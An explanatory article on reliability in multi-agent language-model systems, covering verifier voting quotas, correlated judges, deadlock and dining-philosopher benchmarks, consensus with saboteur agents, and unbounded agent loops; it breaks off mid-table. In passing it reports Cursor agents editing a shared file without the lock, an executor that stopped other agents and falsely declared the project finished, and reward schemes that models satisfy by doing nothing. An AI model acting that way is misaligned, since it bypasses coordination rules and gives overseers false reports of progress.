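A simple majority is not always the best quota, because accepting a bad plan may do more harm than rejecting a good one. Suppose five verifiers each accept a good plan with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2, independently. If a is the chance that one verifier accepts, the chance that at least q accept is the sum, for i from q to 5, of

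C(5, i) · aⁱ · (1 − a)⁵⁻ⁱ

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i verifiers from five. In the last two columns of the table, the planner submits a new plan after every rejection, and half of its plans are good.

| Quota | Accepts a good plan | Accepts a bad plan | Average rounds | Bad plans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 1.9 | 5.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.67% | 2.2 | 0.73% |
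| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.03% | 3.4 | 0.05% |

Requiring four approvals instead of three cuts bad acceptances by nearly 90% and adds only about a quarter of a round. Requiring unanimity is safer still, but it rejects two in five good plans.

A weak planner makes it harder to choose a quota. If only one plan in ten is good, accepting a plan takes an average of 6.6 rounds with a quota of three, 10.2 with a quota of four and 16.9 under unanimity. The share of accepted plans that are bad is 34%, 6% and 0.5% respectively. If runs stopped after ten rounds, 54% would end with no plan accepted under unanimity, compared with 19% under a quota of three.

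These figures also depend on what happens to rejected plans. If the planner resubmits the same bad plan and the verifiers judge it afresh each time, it will eventually pass, after an average of 17 rounds with a quota of three and 3,125 under unanimity. If the verifiers always repeat their verdicts, a rejected plan can never pass, and unanimity permanently blocks 41% of good plans.

Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a panel of this kind, which requests a new answer whenever too few checkers approve. In one test, a customer service chatbot running on the old GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from an attacker. Without checkers, 11 of its 50 replies revealed something about the password. Individual checkers approved 95% of safe replies and 18% of unsafe ones, close to the rates in the example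 above. With six checkers, 32 of 1,000 accepted replies were unsafe.

Watts and Sokol had made two predictions. One gave every unsafe reply the same chance of approval and predicted a failure rate of 2.2%. The other used a separate approval rate for each reply in a sample and predicted 4.2%. The actual rate, 3.2%, was between the two. Some unsafe replies are better than others at fooling checkers, and those are the ones that get through. In a second test, a user pressed a model to change its answer to a mathematics problem, and here the simpler prediction of 15.5% was almost exactly right. (The paper gives the quota as four of six, but its formulas reproduce the simpler predictions only with a quota of three.)

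Watts and Sokol also prove that, with well-chosen panel sizes and quotas, the failure rate falls exponentially as spending rises, provided the answer most likely to be approved is a good one. If a bad answer is most likely to be approved, a larger panel with a higher quota will select it more reliably.

### When verifiers make the same mistakes

Verifiers that are all language models may miss the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much this reduces the value of a panel. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

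The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. Nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At this correlation, no number of additional judges could raise the figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

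The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the sample was chosen to include many items on which people disagree. But on a separate test of choosing the better of two answers, the nine judges were again equivalent to only about two independent votes.

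Correlation between verifiers changes which quota is best. Suppose the five verifiers in the earlier example all return the same verdict on 40% of plans and judge the rest independently. Each still accepts 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, and the correlation between any two is 0.4, about what Kohli found.

| Quota | Accepts a good plan | Accepts a bad plan | Average rounds | Bad plans among those accepted |
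|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 95.5% | 11.5% | 1.9 | 10.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.1% | 8.4% | 2.0 | 8.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 71.4% | 8.0% | 2.5 | 10.1% |

Unanimity now accepts a bad plan 8% of the time, 250 times as often as with independent verifiers. It is also worse than a quota of four in both of the last two columns. Nearly all the bad plans that get four votes also get the fifth, because they are the ones that every verifier misjudges. Requiring the fifth vote therefore removes few bad plans while rejecting many more good ones.

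Adding more votes of the same kind can't fix this, and neither can counting them differently. Kohli tried established methods of weighting the judges, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and that of independent judges. A verifier that uses different evidence, such as the results of running the program instead of reading it, is more likely to help. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that an extra vote matters only where it can change the result, so a verifier may be useful mainly on a small set of close cases, and its average correlation with the others may not show its value.

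### A panel that could not accept anything

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, October 2026) shows how a strict quota can fail in practice. It describes a multi-agent proof search on an open problem about error-correcting codes, in which two parties exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them. The problem is to find the largest fraction of erasures that such a code can survive. Earlier work had shown that 3/5 is achievable and 2/3 is not. The system's proofs were informal, so no proof checker could test them.

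In this system, a prover writes an attempt, and a coordinator decides only whether it is presented as complete. Complete attempts go to three verifiers, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the search succeeds only if all three approve. If a verifier crashes, runs out of turns or returns output the software can't read, the system records a rejection. Xu and colleagues ran the search three times, each with a different model as prover, for a total of 186 hours and $5,694. The provers made 37 attempts, of which 12 reached the verifiers, and none of those 12 passed.

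Ten of the 36 reviews, all from the Claude verifier, contained no mathematical judgment. In eight cases the software found no readable verdict, and in two the connection to the model failed. Each failure occurred in a different round, so acceptance was impossible in ten of the 12 verification rounds, regardless of whether the proof was correct. The runs finished normally, and nothing in their output distinguished these failures from real rejections.

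The panel also blocked three approvals that were probably mistaken. The Gemini verifier accepted three attempts to prove that the answer is 2/3, calling one "mathematically rigorous, complete", but the GPT verifier rejected all three. With Gemini as its only verifier, the system would have announced a solution to the open problem three times. No expert has checked the attempts, but Xu and colleagues report no progress on the problem.

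The evidence for the design fault is stronger than the evidence for the value of disagreement. Under unanimity, a missing verdict acts as a veto as a matter of arithmetic, so the fault affects any panel with that rule. Suppose each of the five independent verifiers in the earlier example fails to return a verdict 5% of the time, and the system counts this as a rejection. Unanimity then accepts 46% of good plans instead of 59%, while a quota of three accepts 98% instead of 99%.

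The evidence that disagreement is valuable comes from three cases and one lenient verifier. The GPT verifier rejected all 12 attempts, so its results could reflect either careful checking or a tendency to reject everything. Ten of the 12 attempts came from the run in which Gemini was also the prover. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of getting a second opinion or of not letting a model grade its own work.

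Both lessons can guide the same design. Each of the three approvals had only one vote, so a quota of two out of three would also have blocked them, while leaving acceptance possible in all 12 rounds. However, it would offer less protection against two verifiers making the same mistake. A designer who wants to keep unanimity can record a missing verdict as missing, rerun that verifier, and alert the operator if it keeps failing. The unread proof still doesn't pass, but the record shows that the verifier failed rather than that it rejected the proof.

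The false rejections also affected later work. The system extracted lemmas (intermediate results) from both proofs and reviews and stored them in a library shared across all runs. Since no attempt could pass, every review criticized a failed attempt, and 24 of the 93 new lemmas came from these reviews. Some of the 24 were statements that a verifier had made only to refute a proof, but the library stored them without that context. About 12% of the library's answers to provers cited at least one of the 24, although Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this did harm.

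### Voting until one answer leads

A fixed panel spends as many votes on an easy question as on a hard one. An alternative is to keep sampling answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If there are only two possible answers and each sample is independently right with probability p, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

This follows from pairing each sequence of votes in which the right answer wins with its mirror image, in which right and wrong votes are swapped and the wrong answer wins. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it is also the ratio between the two answers' chances of winning.

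If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win and each sample is right 90% of the time, the rule picks the right answer 99.9% of the time and needs fewer than four votes on average. If samples are right only 60% of the time, it picks the right answer 77% of the time and needs about eight votes. Requiring a lead of ten would raise this to 98% but would need about 48 votes. If samples are right less than half the time, a larger required lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

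Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, models had made mistakes after at most a few hundred moves.

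Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from OpenAI. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The system sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. It completed the whole puzzle without an error.

The formula shows why a lead of three was enough. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, a system that takes a single answer per move has practically no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Each extra vote in the lead cuts the error rate by a constant factor, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

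The result depended on dividing the task into small steps, and on Meyerson and colleagues supplying both the steps and the strategy. An ordinary program can solve the puzzle, so the experiment tested whether models can follow a plan reliably, not whether they can find one. Small steps matter because long answers rarely match exactly. By the paper's formula, if single moves are right 99% of the time, asking each call for 1,000 moves instead of one would make the run more than 10,000 times as expensive. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) likewise attributes the success to combining small steps with a check on each one.

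The right answer also had to be the most likely one at every step, because a single exception could have ruined the run. In a trial, two passes over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps had no errors in common. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected if errors were independent, especially when the software tried to repair badly formatted answers. Discarding very long or badly formatted answers reduced these shared errors. Even so, one step took 18 votes before the right move won, for no apparent reason.

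Most importantly, the samples had to share an aim and vary at random. If the shop's three critics voted by this rule, each would vote for its own favourite every time, so plans A, B and C would stay tied and the vote would never end.

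## Deadlock when components wait for one another

Components can get stuck while each is still waiting for another, even if they agree on every goal. When critics veto every plan, by contrast, each has already given its verdict, and more time would change nothing. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether a scheduler could have let every component finish by choosing the order in which they acted. If so, the components are in a circular wait. If not, they disagree and need a different plan or voting rule.

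### Four conditions for a circular wait

Suppose two workers in the online shop's agent are improving the search page. One locks the page's code and then needs the test database. The other locks the database and then needs the code. Each keeps its lock until it has finished, so both wait forever. In 1971, Edward Coffman and two colleagues listed four conditions that must all hold for such a deadlock to occur, so removing any one prevents it.

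| Condition | In the example | A way to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Only one worker at a time can use the code or the database. | Give each worker its own copy. |
| Hold and wait | Each worker keeps one lock while it waits for another. | Make workers claim everything they need at once, or nothing. |
| No preemption | Nothing can take a lock away from a worker. | Let locks expire. |
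| Circular wait | Each worker waits for the other. | Make all workers lock the code before the database. |

Each remedy has a drawback. Someone has to merge the separate copies later. Claiming everything at once requires knowing in advance what a task will need, which a language-model agent often discovers only by starting it. An expired lock can leave a file half edited. A fixed order works only if every worker follows it.

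Software can also detect a deadlock by recording which component is waiting for which and checking for a cycle. This would detect a deadlock in which the shop's safety and speed critics wait for each other, even though neither holds a lock.

### The dining philosophers

The standard illustration of deadlock comes from Dijkstra's *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* (1971). Five philosophers sit around a table and alternate between thinking and eating. One fork lies between each pair of neighbours, and eating the spaghetti takes two, so neighbours can never eat at the same time. In the obvious program, a hungry philosopher picks up the left fork and then the right, eats, and puts both down.

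If all five philosophers get hungry at once, each picks up the left fork and then waits for the right one, which a neighbour is holding. None of them will put down a fork before eating, so they all wait forever.

One classical way to prevent deadlock is to acquire resources in a fixed order. The forks are numbered from 0 to 4 around the table, and every philosopher picks up the lower-numbered of the two nearest forks first. Whoever holds the highest-numbered fork in use then either has both forks already or needs one with a higher number, which must be free, so somebody can always continue.

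The other way to prevent deadlock is to break the symmetry. If five philosophers follow identical deterministic rules and act in step, they always do the same thing, and since they can't all eat at once, none of them ever eats. Deadlock can't occur if one philosopher reaches for the right fork first while the others start with the left.

These cures are equivalent on a round table. Numbering the forks makes the philosopher between forks 4 and 0 reach first in the opposite direction from the others, and any mixture of left-first and right-first philosophers matches some numbering. A fixed order is more general because it also works when components share resources in more complicated patterns.

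Philosophers who put down a fork when they can't get the second one can still go without eating. If all five act in step, they pick up their left forks, put them down and pick them up again without end, which is a livelock. Dijkstra describes a similar fault in another program as "After you"-"After you" blocking.

### Language models at the table

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had language models play the philosophers. Each philosopher was a separate instance of the same model. At each of up to 30 steps, it saw the state of its two forks and chose to grab the left one, grab the right one, release what it held or wait. A philosopher with both forks automatically ate and put them down. The default prompt included a description of deadlock, in which everyone holds one fork and waits forever, and an instruction to avoid it.

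The table gives results for five philosophers who could not send messages, with 20 or 30 runs for each model. For comparison, one agent chose its actions at random.

| Agent | Deadlock when all act at once | Group meals per step when all act at once | Deadlock when they take turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.45 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.46 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.44 | 25% |
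| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.27 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Random | 13% | 0.30 | 0% |

All five models deadlocked more often than the random agent when all philosophers acted at once, although for GPT-5.2 the difference could be chance. The random agent probably deadlocked less because it kept dropping its forks. But GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 each ate nearly 50% more than the random agent, so the deadlock rate alone makes them look worse than they were. All five models now have successors.

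These rates also include runs that were not permanently deadlocked. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted a run as deadlocked as soon as every fork was held and no philosopher had two, even though a philosopher could still have released one at the next step. They also counted runs that reached the time limit before the philosophers had eaten enough, which explains the high rate for Claude Opus 4.5 when the philosophers took turns. In its failed runs, it waited in about 36% of its actions, compared with 11% for Gemini, and ran out of time.

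However, the paper cannot have applied the rule about time limits uniformly. When random agents took turns, the five together ate at most about 1.4 meals per run, yet none of these runs counted as a deadlock. The figures for simultaneous action are more informative because agents acting at the same time can form a circular wait in a single step.

### What brought the rate down

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the highest rate. All rows below are for simultaneous action.

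| Change | Deadlock | Group meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| Prompt gives the rules but no goal | 100% | 0 |
| Philosophers remember the last five steps | 90% | 0.27 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Prompt says to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Prompt says to wait a turn or two sometimes | 0% | 0.28 |
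| Even-numbered philosophers start with the right fork, odd-numbered with the left | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

Most of these conditions had only 20 runs, so an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. The drop from 90% is still far too large to be due to chance.

The odd-even rule breaks the symmetry and is consistent with a fixed order for picking up forks, so it rules out the circular wait if every philosopher follows it. It produced the most meals of any condition with five philosophers, but distributed them very unevenly. The instruction to sometimes wait relies on chance to make it unlikely that all five will reach for a fork at once, and philosophers who hold back eat less.

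A single round of messages probably failed because all the philosophers announced their plans at the same time, so they could see a clash but had no chance to agree on who would give way. Three rounds gave them that chance, and they then followed their announced plans 76% of the time. However, each run needed four to five times as many model calls.

The effect of group size is close to what chance would produce. Gemini's deadlock rate of 90% over 30 steps at a table of five corresponds to a risk of about 7.4% per step. If a table of ten gets stuck about as often as two separate tables of five get stuck in the same step, its risk per step is 0.074², or about 0.55%, which adds up to 15% over 30 steps. Gemini's actual rate at a table of ten was 10%. For Llama 4 Maverick, the same calculation predicts about 7%, and the actual rate was 17%.

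A larger table therefore makes this circular wait unlikely, though still possible. But where any two components can block each other, as the shop's two workers do, adding components creates more possible circular waits.

### No deadlock and no dinner

A low deadlock rate can also mean that nothing is happening. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested newer models in a different version of the game. The philosophers took turns in random order for five rounds, and eating was a separate action. A deadlock meant only that each philosopher held one fork and was waiting for the other, so the rates can't be compared with the earlier ones.

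| Model | Deadlock | Meals per run | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 | 0.866 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.848 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 | 0.827 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 | 0.676 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 | 0.454 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.5 | 0.128 |

Mistral-Small earned nearly the same reward as the best models without eating at all. The reward for a run was

r = D + 0.5·M − 0.3·V − 0.1·I

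where D is 1 if there was no deadlock and 0 otherwise, M is the number of meals per philosopher per round, V is the variance of the philosophers' meal counts, and I is the share of actions that did nothing. Mistral-Small avoided deadlock in 83.3% of its runs and lost 0.006 for idle actions, which accounts for its whole score.

Eating lowered the average reward of the four models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.7, which ate the most, gained 0.053 from eating but lost 0.063 because some philosophers ate more than others. Philosophers who passed every turn would have scored 0.9, more than any model in the table. In a related experiment, one small DeepSeek model scored a perfect 1.0 because the software could not read any of its actions.

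Training on such a reward risks teaching components to avoid blocking one another by doing nothing, though the evidence that this happens is weak. Hasan and BusiReddyGari trained Qwen3-14B on the reward in a single run. The model ate even less than before, but it deadlocked slightly more often and its reward did not rise.

### Agreement as another form of waiting

Components that share no files or tools may still have to wait for one another's decisions. In a *consensus* problem, several processes start with different values and must settle on one. A good method has *safety*, which means the group never reaches a wrong agreement, such as one that leaves two components acting on different plans. It also has *liveness*, which means the group eventually agrees.

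Safety and liveness are each easy to guarantee alone. A group can avoid every bad decision by never deciding, and it can always finish if each member acts immediately on its first idea. A panel that requires unanimity and counts a crashed verifier as a rejection protects safety but not liveness, because a single crash blocks approval.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic method can guarantee both that processes reach a decision and that their decisions agree if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one process might silently stop. This holds even if the processes only have to choose between 0 and 1, every message eventually arrives intact and no process sends false information. The guarantee is impossible because the other processes cannot tell whether a silent process has stopped or is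 just slow. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, but if they go ahead without it, it may still be running and reach a different decision.

The proof follows situations in which both outcomes are still possible, and its first part shows that at least one starting situation is like this. Otherwise, the starting values would fix the outcome, and changing them one process at a time would at some point turn a start that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1. But if the process whose value changed stops before it sends anything, the others can't tell the two starts apart. They must then reach the same decision in both, which is a contradiction.

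The second part shows that an undecided situation can stay undecided. For any message due next, some order of deliveries ends with that message and leaves both outcomes possible. Otherwise, a single step by one process would settle the outcome. If that process paused at that point, the others would have to decide without any information about which outcome its step had settled, and it might then resume and decide the opposite. Repeating the argument produces a run in which every message arrives but no process ever decides.

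The theorem shows that such a run exists, not that it is likely. Fischer and colleagues point to timing assumptions and to randomized methods that finish with probability 1 as ways around it. An agent that puts a time limit on each model call makes a timing assumption. It treats any component that misses the limit as stopped, which will sometimes be wrong.

### Language models that fail to agree

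The impossibility theorem does not explain why language models fail to agree in experiments, because the agents in these experiments communicate in regular rounds and none of them crashes. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents and gave each agent a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent announced a number with a reason, read the others' announcements and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A group succeeded only if all its agents held the same number and that number was one of the starting values. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number.

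Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, although none included an adversary. In most of the failed runs, the agents stalled until time ran out, so they were fairly safe but often not live. They would have succeeded every time if, after the first round, they had all adopted the lowest number announced.

The success rate fell from 46.6% for groups of 4 agents to 33.3% for groups of 16. When the prompt warned that some agents might be malicious, the larger of the two models succeeded in 59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% without the warning, and took about twice as long to agree. When Berdoz and colleagues added real saboteurs to a group of eight honest agents, even one greatly reduced the success rate. The saboteurs mostly prevented agreement and rarely caused a wrong one.

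The experiment tested two small models from Alibaba. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. With such a large gap between two small models, the experiment gives little indication of how often much stronger models would stall.

Ordinary code can supply much of what such agents lack. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) applied a filter from classical consensus theory to agents running Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model. Before an agent sees the latest proposals, the filter removes a set number of the lowest and the same number of the highest. The table shows how often 15 honest agents ended with the same number when the filter removed six proposals from each end.

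| Saboteurs | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| 2 | 3 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| 4 | 2 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |

With no saboteurs, the filter leaves only about three of the 15 proposals, all close to the middle, so every agent sees nearly the same few numbers and has little to disagree about. The saboteurs in this experiment proposed extreme numbers, which the filter removes, but Anand and Pappas note that a subtler saboteur could stay within the range of the honest agents' proposals. Their definition of success was also looser, because they counted agreement on any number. In a network where agents heard from only some of the others, the filter helped little because the agents already agreed fairly often without it.

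The filter works only on options that can be ordered from lowest to highest. It could help the shop's components agree on how many seconds to keep search results, but it couldn't choose between plans A, B and C, which have no such order.

### Coding agents that held the lock too long

Cursor's coding agents showed both kinds of waiting in practice. In the company's first design, agents of equal status claimed tasks through one file protected by a lock, and most of them spent their time waiting. Lin reports that some tried to acquire a lock they already held. With an ordinary lock, such an agent waits for itself, which is a circular wait involving only one agent. Others changed the file without taking the lock.

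In *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026), Lin adds that more prompting did not fix this. The agents did not seem to understand the significance of holding a lock, and they rarely used a tool for waiting on another agent's work.

Most of the delay came from agents queueing for a lock rather than waiting for one another in a circle. With a single lock, every agent in the queue waits while the holder works. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is worse for language models than for ordinary programs because an agent may take minutes to complete one set of changes, blocking the others throughout. The usual alternative is to let all agents proceed and make an agent start again if its information has gone out of date, but this discards minutes of work at every conflict. *CoAgent* instead tells the agent what has changed, and the agent repairs only the parts of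 its work that depended on it.

Cursor mainly reduced the need to wait. Besides the planner, workers and judge, the new design had an executor, which took responsibility for the plan and handed out the tasks. This resolved many of the coordination problems, but each cycle of work still had to wait for its slowest worker. Cursor then merged the planner into the executor and removed the judge. The executor now had too many jobs, and it began to sleep at random, stop other agents and declare the project finished too early.

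In the design that followed, a planner owns the whole project and can give parts of it to subplanners. Each worker changes its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested the task. Separate copies largely remove mutual exclusion, one of Coffman's conditions for deadlock. Workers do not communicate with one another, so none waits for another's reply.

Cursor also removed two checkpoints that had held up the whole system. One was an integrator that reviewed and merged the output of hundreds of workers. The other was a requirement that the code be completely correct before every commit (a saved set of changes), which meant that one typo could stop everyone, and many agents then got in one another's way trying to fix it. Cursor chose to accept a small, steady rate of errors and suggests a final clean-up before release. This gives up some safety for liveness, which is reasonable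 when later work can repair a mistake but a poor choice for an agent whose actions nobody can undo.

### Does the protocol matter more than the model?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude from *DPBench* that whether agents deadlock depends on the protocol, meaning the rules by which they act and communicate, and not on the model's capability. Their results show that the protocol can make an enormous difference, but not that the model matters less, because they tested nearly all the protocol changes on one model, the one with the most room to improve. Models also differ greatly under the same protocol. Qwen3-14B, for example, reached agreement about four times as often as Qwen3-8B.

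A better test varies both the models and the protocol. In July 2026, Cursor had its old and new systems build a version of the database program SQLite from its manual alone. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reports results for four combinations of models. After four hours, the old system's databases passed between 11% and 77% of a hidden set of tests, and the new system's passed between 73% and 85%. The choice of models therefore changed the pass rate by up to 66 percentage points under the old protocol, but by only 12 under the new one.

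Under the old system, agents running Grok 4.5 made 68,000 commits in two hours and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts between their changes, and Cursor paused the run. Under the new system, they had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. The new system gives each conflict to a neutral agent, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. It also makes planners record design decisions in shared documents, after some had repeatedly reversed each other's changes to the same files.

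The comparison involves only one task, and Cursor changed many things at once, so it cannot show which changes mattered. It also leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that fitted the new system worst. Cursor had intended to include it, but it went into runaway spirals under the existing prompts, and there was no time to adjust them. Including it might have made the range under the new protocol much wider.

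A rule in a prompt works only if the model follows it. Gemini followed the odd-even rule, but Cursor's agents failed to follow the rules for locks. Software can enforce a rule whichever model is used. For example, Dijkstra mentions an operation that picks up both forks or neither. If that were the only way to take a fork, no philosopher could hold one while waiting for another. There would then be no circular wait whether GPT-5.2, Mistral-Small or a random number generator chose the actions, although Mistral-Small might still not eat.

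## Endless loops in agent systems as built

A deadlocked agent stops producing output, so the fault is easy to notice. A livelock is harder to detect because every component keeps working and the log fills with drafts, reviews and tool calls. Each entry may look reasonable, so someone has to measure progress as well as activity.

Programmers prove that a loop ends in much the same way, by finding a whole number that falls in every round and can't go below zero. Suppose the online shop's new search page fails 12 tests, and the agent keeps a revision only if it lowers the number of failures. The agent can then keep at most 12 revisions. It could still write and reject revisions forever, but if it also gives up after five rejections in a row, it stops within 60 rounds.

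Without the rule about keeping revisions, the number of failures could alternate between 3 and 2 for as long as the planner and critic kept working. The number of rounds left before a fixed limit is the only number that falls regardless of what the components do.

### What makes a loop unbounded

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied unbounded loops. In these loops, the result of one step leads back to an earlier step, something outside the program's control determines whether the loop repeats, and no limit covers the whole path. The deciding factor is often a model's output, but it can also be an error or an outside service's reply.

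The main example comes from bisheng, an open-source project that includes code for calling models from the Chinese company Moonshot. The code sends the conversation to the model and reads a field that records why the model stopped writing. If the model stopped to request a web search, the code adds the request and a tool message to the conversation and calls the model again. The code has no counter or time limit, so the loop continues until the model stops for a reason other than a tool request.

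Each pass also sends a longer conversation than the last. If the first pass sends one unit of text and each later pass sends one unit more than the one before, ten passes send 55 units in total and a hundred send 5,050.

When the model asks for a tool other than web search, the code runs a "break" statement that exits only the inner loop over the model's tool requests. The outer loop continues, so the code adds nothing to the conversation and sends the model exactly the same request again.

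Loops like this usually end because the model stops calling tools. If the chance of stopping is above zero and the same in every round, the loop is certain to end, and very long runs are extremely rare. The danger is that this chance shrinks as the run goes on, which could happen if repeated steps in the prompt make further repetition more likely. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models can enter self-reinforcing loops that are difficult to escape.

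The table compares three loops that differ only in their chance of stopping in round n.

| Chance of stopping in round n | Still running after 10 rounds | Still running after 100 rounds | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 11% | Practically none | 5 rounds |
| 1/(n + 1) | 9% | 1% | Infinite |
| 1/(n + 1)² | 55% | 50% | Infinite |

The first two loops look almost the same in a ten-round test. Every run of the second loop eventually ends, but a few are so long that the average length is infinite. In the third loop, half of all runs never end, even though every round has some chance of being the last.

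Most frameworks (software libraries for building agents) offer a limit on steps or turns, but developers can leave it out, switch it off or put it in the wrong place. Hou and colleagues give the example of an agent with a turn limit inside a loop run by an evaluator. If the agent can take 20 turns per run and the evaluator can send the work back any number of times, the total number of turns has no limit. If the evaluator can send the work back at most nine times, the agent runs at most ten times and takes at most 200 turns.

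### A search through 6,549 projects

To see how common such code is, Hou and colleagues built a program that looks for unbounded loops without running the agents. They applied it to 6,549 Python projects on GitHub that use one of eight frameworks. The program flagged 340 possible cases, which a language model narrowed to 74. Human reviewers confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects.

| Pattern | Confirmed failures |
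|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or rejection | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Chat between several agents with no turn limit | 14 |
| Workflow that leads back to an earlier step | 9 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 |

Two frameworks, LangGraph and AutoGen, account for 45 of the 68. In both, developers connect steps or agents through the framework, so a loop may not look like one in the code.

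One of the retry failures occurs in a project called LiteRAG, where no other component can stop the planner. The program asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until it can read the reply. If it rejects the plan, it starts the whole procedure again. Neither loop has a limit, and the program silently ignores errors that might have alerted someone.

An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar fault, though it uses only one model. If the model returns neither text nor a tool request, the program adds the line "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and tries again, with no limit on the number of retries.

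The 47 projects are 0.7% of those searched, but the share of agents that loop could be higher or lower. The reviewers confirmed that the code would allow an endless loop, not that one had occurred, and many of these loops may end after a pass or two every time. The search left out agents that make no progress for reasons the code doesn't show, such as a critic that always finds another fault. It also would not have counted an agent with a limit of 10,000 rounds. No one read all the other projects to see what the program had missed.

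### Failures in recorded runs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected records of 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. The models came from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, all now several generations old.

| Type of failure | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
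| Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% |

Repetition was the most common of the 14 failure types, making up about one in six failures. The agents failed to recognise when to stop about twice as often as they stopped too early. One run can contain several failures, so these figures don't measure the share of runs that had each problem.

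In many designs, verification determines when the loop ends. The loop runs too long if the verifier rejects good work and ends too soon if it accepts bad work. The two verification categories together make up 17.3% of the failures, but they don't separate these two effects.

Cemri and colleagues also compared two systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, on the same tasks with the same Qwen model. Both systems imitate a software company, with agents in different roles. In 100 runs of each, ChatDev had 96 recorded cases of repeated steps and 94 of not recognising when to stop, while MetaGPT had 35 and 3. The design of a composite agent can therefore greatly affect how often it loops. The comparison cannot show whether either system looped more than a single agent would have, because both are composite.

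### Does composition cause the loops?

Single agents loop too. *TIDE* (2026) measures this in 17 models, each acting alone in five environments. It records the state of the environment after every action and looks for cycles, in which the agent returns to an earlier state. An action that changes nothing also counts as a cycle. Returning once is not a fault, since the agent may then try something new. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that repeat the cycle the agent has just completed.

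The table gives the loop ratio for six of the models in three environments: stacking blocks, crossing a grid with holes in it, and buying products on a simulated website.

| Model | Blocks | Grid | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 51.0% | 63.3% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 15.8% | 32.0% | 36.7% |
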